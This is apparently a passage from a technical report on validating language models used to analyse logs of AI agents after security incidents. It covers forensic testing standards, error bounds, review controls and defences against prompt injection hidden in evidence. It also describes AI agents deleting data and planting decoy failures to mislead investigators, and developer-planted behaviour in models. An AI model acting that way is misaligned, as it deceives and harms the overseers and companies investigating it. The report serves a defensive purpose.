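Blocking a self-hosted model's network access does not remove behavior it learned in training. A developer could in principle train a model to overlook a particular group's tools, for example. CAISI reported no such behavior in GLM-5.2, but its tests covered capability, refusals and hijacking by outsiders, not behavior the developer had planted.

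The same concern applies to American models. Customers can't inspect the weights of a hosted model, and the provider may change it between runs. The best-documented conflict of interest so far involved an American model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wijk and colleagues used to investigate its own conduct. An investigator studying an attack by Z.ai's agents, or by a Chinese state group, would have a similar reason to avoid relying on GLM-5.2 alone. A developer's connection to the incident is therefore a better basis for choosing a model than its nationality.

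Someone other than the developer could also tamper with a downloaded copy. Hugging Face, which distributes GLM-5.2, was the victim of the July intrusion, though it found no evidence of changes to public models. A company that recorded the hashes of its model files before an incident can use them to check whether anyone has altered the files since, but not to learn how Z.ai trained the model.

Local hosting doesn't remove legal risk either. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that by August 2026 the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI. A downloaded model would keep running after a ban, but a company might no longer be allowed to use it.

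## Validating an analysis model before relying on it

A company that has chosen an analysis model and a server to run it on still doesn't know how often the model will misread the company's own logs. Forensic laboratories have the same problem with ordinary software, so they test each tool on data whose contents they already know. Much of this practice also applies to language models, but some of it assumes that a tool always gives the same output for the same input.

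### How laboratories test forensic tools

The US standards agency NIST tests software that law enforcement uses. Its testing project, described in NIST's *CFTT Methodology Overview* (2003), separates forensic work into functions, such as copying a disk or searching for a string, and develops a test method for each. Staff from NIST and law enforcement write the requirements and test cases for a type of tool, then publish them for comment. NIST's *Forensic String Searching Tool Test Assertions and Test Plan* uses test assertions, which are specific conditions a tester can check after running a test. Each assertion has at least one test case, with a detailed procedure and an expected result.

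NIST's *General Test Methodology for Computer Forensic Tools* (2001) also covers repeatability and reproducibility. A result is repeatable if the same method produces it again in the same test environment, and reproducible if the same method produces it in a different one.

The *Current Documents* of the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a group of forensic practitioners, lists a guide to setting up a quality management system under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. That standard requires a laboratory to validate any method that it developed itself or uses outside the method's intended scope, and to keep records detailed enough for somebody to repeat the work. ISO/IEC 27041, which is specifically for investigations of security incidents, advises investigators to define what a method has to achieve, describe the method, and collect evidence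 that it meets those requirements. That evidence can include tests by vendors and other outsiders.

ISO/IEC 17025 is a useful guide to who should do the testing, even though it doesn't bind most companies' response teams, which are not accredited laboratories. A model with a company's own prompts, scripts and rules for splitting logs is closer to a method the company developed than to a standard tool. Published scores for the model alone, such as CAISI's for GLM-5.2, therefore can't replace a test of the whole setup.

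### Why language models fit these methods poorly

NIST (2014) describes the need for forensic tools that "consistently produce accurate and objective results". A language model may answer the same question about the same log differently on the next run, so one run isn't enough to show how it behaves on that log. One run is enough for a string search, which gives the same output every time.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it, as Yun and colleagues note about hosted models. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score. But the scores depend slightly on the order in which processors add numbers, and this order can change with the number of requests a server is handling. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks and all the text that follows. On a self-hosted model, investigators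 can fix the software version and process one request at a time, which removes much of the variation but makes the analysis slower.

Changing the evidence without altering the facts can also change a model's answers. When Yun and colleagues replaced the agents' labels with random strings and provided no lookup table, Luna's answer about which record the agent had cited changed in 25 of 64 cases, and Sonnet's changed in nine. They ran each model only once on each version, so some of these changes may have been random. Either way, a correct answer on one log is weak evidence that the model will be right about a nearly identical one.

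An expected result is also harder to define, because two good timelines of the same incident can differ in wording, grouping and detail. A tester can break the timeline into claims that can be checked exactly, such as when the agent first read a password. Because results vary between runs, the tester has to estimate an error rate over many claims and several runs instead of recording a single pass or fail.

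### Guidance on AI and the status of Rule 707

Practitioners have begun to publish guidance on AI in forensics. SANS offers two frameworks for AI in digital forensics and incident response, and describes one as aligned with SWGDE's best practices. The frameworks address who is accountable for AI-assisted findings, how to preserve the integrity of evidence, and when to trust AI. Sleuth Kit Labs' *AI Principles for Digital Forensics and Investigations (DFIR)* commits the software company to letting investigators review the results and to including references to the source data. These commitments are sensible, but being able to review a result doesn't establish how often such results are wrong.

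A reconstruction may also be used as evidence in court. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires experts to base their testimony on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and to apply those methods reliably to the case. The rule already covers experts who use AI to reach a conclusion, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards when a party offers AI output without an expert.

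Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. A first draft was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but recommended no action on it, and in June the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version would take more than three years to come into effect. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

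LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that opponents of the rule include the American Bar Association, which considers it redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The dispute matters little to an investigator who testifies as an expert, because Rule 702 applies either way.

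The notes to the revised draft are a useful list of questions for investigators even though they have no legal force. They direct judges to consider:

- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether somebody can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it;
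- whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why it works.

The notes add that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable. Validation studies showing a low error rate could change that finding. Nobody can trace a language model's finding through its billions of parameters in any useful detail, so a party would probably depend heavily on such studies. An open-weight model has an advantage here because the other side's expert can run the same weights.

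An investigator can avoid some of these arguments by using the model to find log entries and then testifying about the entries themselves. The model's reliability would still matter for any claim that nothing else happened, because no single entry can establish that.

### An acceptance test

No published standard covers the whole job of reconstructing an agent's actions. The test below combines published methods with steps inferred from the failures described in earlier sections.

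| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Set requirements and pass marks | Published: NIST's assertions and expected results |
| Replay logs with known answers | Published: Yun and colleagues; Studiawan and colleagues |
| Plant real damage and decoys | Inferred from the confusion over decoys in July |
| Remove some records | Published: Yun and colleagues |
| Vary the length of the log | Inferred from tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Anand and colleagues |
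| Repeat the runs | Partly published: Cherif and colleagues repeated multiple-choice questions |
| Score each task separately | Published: NIST's division into functions |

The company should write down the pass marks, and what happens if the model misses them, before anyone sees a result. Yun and colleagues had set an acceptance criterion for Luna in earlier work, but they used Luna even though it missed the criterion, with 40 of 48 answers correct. That did no harm in a study of models' errors, but a response team would be tempted to do the same during an incident. A sensible rule is to use a model that fails on a task only for leads on that task, not for findings.

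To make the test logs, staff can run an agent on an isolated copy of their systems, with fake credentials, and save both its action log and the telemetry. If they use a script to plant 60 credentials, they will know where each one is, and audit records will show which ones the agent read. These logs are better than public ones because no model can have seen them in training. At least one log should come from an agent that did no damage, because the models in Das and colleagues' phone study reported findings even when there was nothing to report.

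The logs then need to contain both real damage and events that resemble it. A tester might plant 20 successful deletions, 20 refused ones, 20 dry runs and 10 decoys, which are failed deletions meant to distract investigators. The agent's written plan for the distraction should stay in the log for five of the decoys. The tester removes it for the other five, so their correct label becomes "failed, purpose unknown". If the model labels all ten as decoys, it is guessing at the intent behind the five that have no plan in the log.

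Testers can check whether the model abstains when it should by removing other records, such as the results of some commands, a few hours of telemetry, or the table that connects an agent's citations to log entries. The test should include each case both with the records intact and with them removed, since a model that always abstained would otherwise do well. The model also needs more than one way to report an absence. Yun and colleagues recommend distinguishing an empty result (none of the cited records contains the value), a missing field (the agent gave no citation) and insufficient evidence (nobody can tell what the agent cited).

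The tester plants the same events in logs of, say, 500, 5,000 and 17,600 entries, and varies their positions so that some pairs of related entries fall on opposite sides of a split. The extra entries should be real failed attempts by an agent, because harmless filler would make the planted events too easy to find.

Running each test five times would show which errors vary between runs. Suppose a model finds 30 of 40 credentials in every run, finds another six in about half the runs, and never finds the last four. Its average recall is 33 out of 40, or about 83 percent. Combining the five runs would raise recall to about 90 percent, but would also combine their false entries. More runs will not find the last four credentials, so they need a different method, such as a script that decodes payloads. Testers should also keep every bad run. Yun and colleagues kept wrong answers as data instead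 of retrying them.

Averaging across tasks can hide a serious failure. A model that scores 99 percent on decoding, 98 percent on ordering events and 60 percent on listing credentials averages 86 percent, even though it misses two credentials in five. The tester should also run a simple script on the same tasks. If the script does as well as the model, as it did in the banking test, there is no reason to use the model for that task.

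The company should leave some of the test logs unopened until its prompts are final. Otherwise it may tune the prompts to those logs, and the scores will overstate how well the model handles a new incident.

### What a clean sample establishes

During a real incident there are no known answers, so investigators have to check a sample of findings against the log. Suppose they check 300 findings chosen at random and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^300. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

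(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a sample of n findings contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is approximately 3 ÷ n, which also gives 1 percent here. With one finding for each of Hugging Face's roughly 6,280 clusters, an error-free sample of 300 would still be compatible with about 63 wrong clusters, or about 60 using an exact calculation for sampling from a fixed set. A single error in the sample would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent, or 99 clusters.

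The calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every error in the findings they check. If they notice only 80 percent, the bound for a sample in which they find no errors rises to about 1.25 percent, or 78 clusters. Tired reviewers reading plausible text could easily miss more.

Small tests support much weaker claims than their scores suggest. Khatiwala and colleagues found two errors among 42 extracted items, a rate of about 5 percent, but the 95 percent upper confidence bound on that rate is about 14 percent. By the same calculation, a model that finds all of 10 planted credentials in the acceptance test could have a true recall as low as 74 percent. To support a recall of at least 95 percent, it would have to find all of 59. Those credentials also need to be in different kinds of places, because 59 passwords in identical settings files amount to a single test.

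### Rare errors need targeted checks

An upper bound of 1 percent on the overall error rate doesn't limit the harm the errors cause. The 63 wrong clusters could all be miscounted login attempts, or they could include the theft of a signing key. If ten of the 6,280 clusters contained a theft that the model had labeled harmless, a random sample of 300 would have only a 39 percent chance of including at least one of them. If there were only one such cluster, the chance would be less than 5 percent.

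Investigators need to check every cluster where an error would be serious and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 200 clusters involve secrets, administrator rights or outgoing data. Checking all 200 and a sample of 300 others at five minutes each would take about 42 hours, or two days for three people. A script should select the 200 from audit records and lists of sensitive files and machines. If the model selected them, it would leave out any thefts it had already classified as harmless.

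Both checks start from clusters or findings, so they can't reveal an event that is missing from the log. Telemetry may contain the event, and the two-list estimate described earlier gives a rough minimum for how many credentials are missing from both lists.

### Controls during an incident

Every finding should cite the entries that support it, using identifiers that a script attached before the model read the log.

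Deterministic checks come next, before anyone reviews the findings. A script can confirm that each cited entry exists, that quoted text matches the entry exactly, and that each timestamp is correct after conversion to UTC. It can also look for a matching audit record for any action described as successful, and reject a sequence in which the agent uses a token before obtaining it. Chen describes how Talos relies on scripts in a similar way.

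A second model can then answer the most important questions from the same evidence, without seeing the first model's answers. It should come from a different developer than the first model and, if possible, the agent under investigation. In the banking test, Sonnet read 17 logs from agents that ran on another Claude model, which Yun and colleagues list as a limitation. A person should review any disagreements between the two models, and a finding still needs its source even when they agree.

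People should review the findings in order of the harm that a mistake would cause. The order below is inferred from the 2026 cases.

| Finding | Harm if it is wrong | Review |
|---|---|---|
| No customer data left the network | The company fails to warn people affected | Two people check the network and storage records |
| A named person or company was responsible | A false accusation | Two people, using evidence from outside the agent's log |
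| The agent could not have read a certain key | A stolen key keeps working | One person checks permissions, or the company replaces the key anyway |
| The intrusion began at a certain time | Investigators miss earlier damage | One person reads the records from before that time |
| A group of login attempts failed | A count is slightly wrong | Random sample |

The first and third findings in the table are claims that something did not happen. They deserve particular suspicion because the model may have missed evidence that it did.

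The reviewer should read the log entries and write down an interpretation before seeing the model's explanation. This takes longer, but it makes the reviewer less likely to accept an explanation because it is fluent. Being swayed in this way may have contributed to the lenient second opinion on the pull request in the METR and Redwood investigation.

### What to record

For each run, investigators should save enough for somebody else to repeat it:

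- a hash of the model file, with the quantized version and the version of the serving software;
- the temperature, random seed, context length and rule for splitting the log;
- the exact prompts, the tools the model could use and its complete output;
- a hash of the evidence supplied, with a list of anything removed from it;
- the name of each reviewer, what that person checked and what changed as a result.

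Keeping the complete output matters because repeating a run may not produce the same text. Investigators can't hash the weights of a hosted model, so they have to identify it by the provider's name for the model, the version the provider reports and the date of the run.

New evidence can turn an unsupported statement into a supported one, as the lookup table did for Sonnet's answer about the bill in the banking test. Yun and colleagues therefore recommend recording which content and links the model had when it produced each finding. If a missing log turns up on the third day of an investigation, investigators can use this record to identify which earlier findings they need to reconsider.

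The record should also include the history of each finding, including corrections. Readers could then tell, for example, whether a model or a person made Hugging Face's original mistake about the entry route.

### When to test again

NIST (2017) notes that a forensic tool may have several versions and releases, and that a test report must identify the one tested. Under ISO/IEC 17025, when a laboratory changes a validated method, it must determine what the change affects and validate the method again if necessary.

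An analysis model needs the full acceptance test again whenever its weights or quantization change. It also needs the test after a change in how the log is split, because the split affects which entries the model sees together. A new log format or an unfamiliar kind of agent requires new test logs, since a model that reads one agent's transcripts well may misread another's field names or shorthand.

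The effect of changing a prompt is easy to underestimate. Yun and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet the same 64 packets of evidence in two experiments with different prompts. Luna found all the records containing a value in 55 cases with the first prompt and 49 with the second, while Sonnet did so in 63 and 64. Some of the difference may be random variation, but a company that had tested only the first prompt would have expected Luna to succeed in 55 cases with the second as well.

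A short test is enough for a minor software update. It is also worth running at the start of every incident in which the company uses a hosted model, because the provider may have changed the model without notice. The test can detect only large drops in recall. With 40 planted credentials, a model whose true recall had fallen to 85 percent would still find at least 36 of them about a quarter of the time. If a team has to change the prompt or model during an incident, it should record which version produced each finding and rerun the analysis behind the most serious ones.

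### Safeguards against misleading evidence

Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) show in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* that evidence can contain text that misleads the model reading it. Before the analysis, investigators should hash and store the original evidence, then give the model read-only access to a working copy. The model should have no network connection and no access to passwords, email or the company's other systems. Investigators should also keep any container where the model runs scripts offline, and delete the container afterwards.

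The model's findings should go into fixed fields in a separate location, where a program treats them only as text. The model should start each case with an empty memory, so nothing carries over from an earlier investigation. Reviewers should be able to see the exact text the model received, next to the original record. Fixed scripts, not another model reading the same evidence, should decide whether a finding has passed its automatic checks. Any finding that clears a suspect or closes a line of inquiry should also have support from a record that the party under investigation could not have written.
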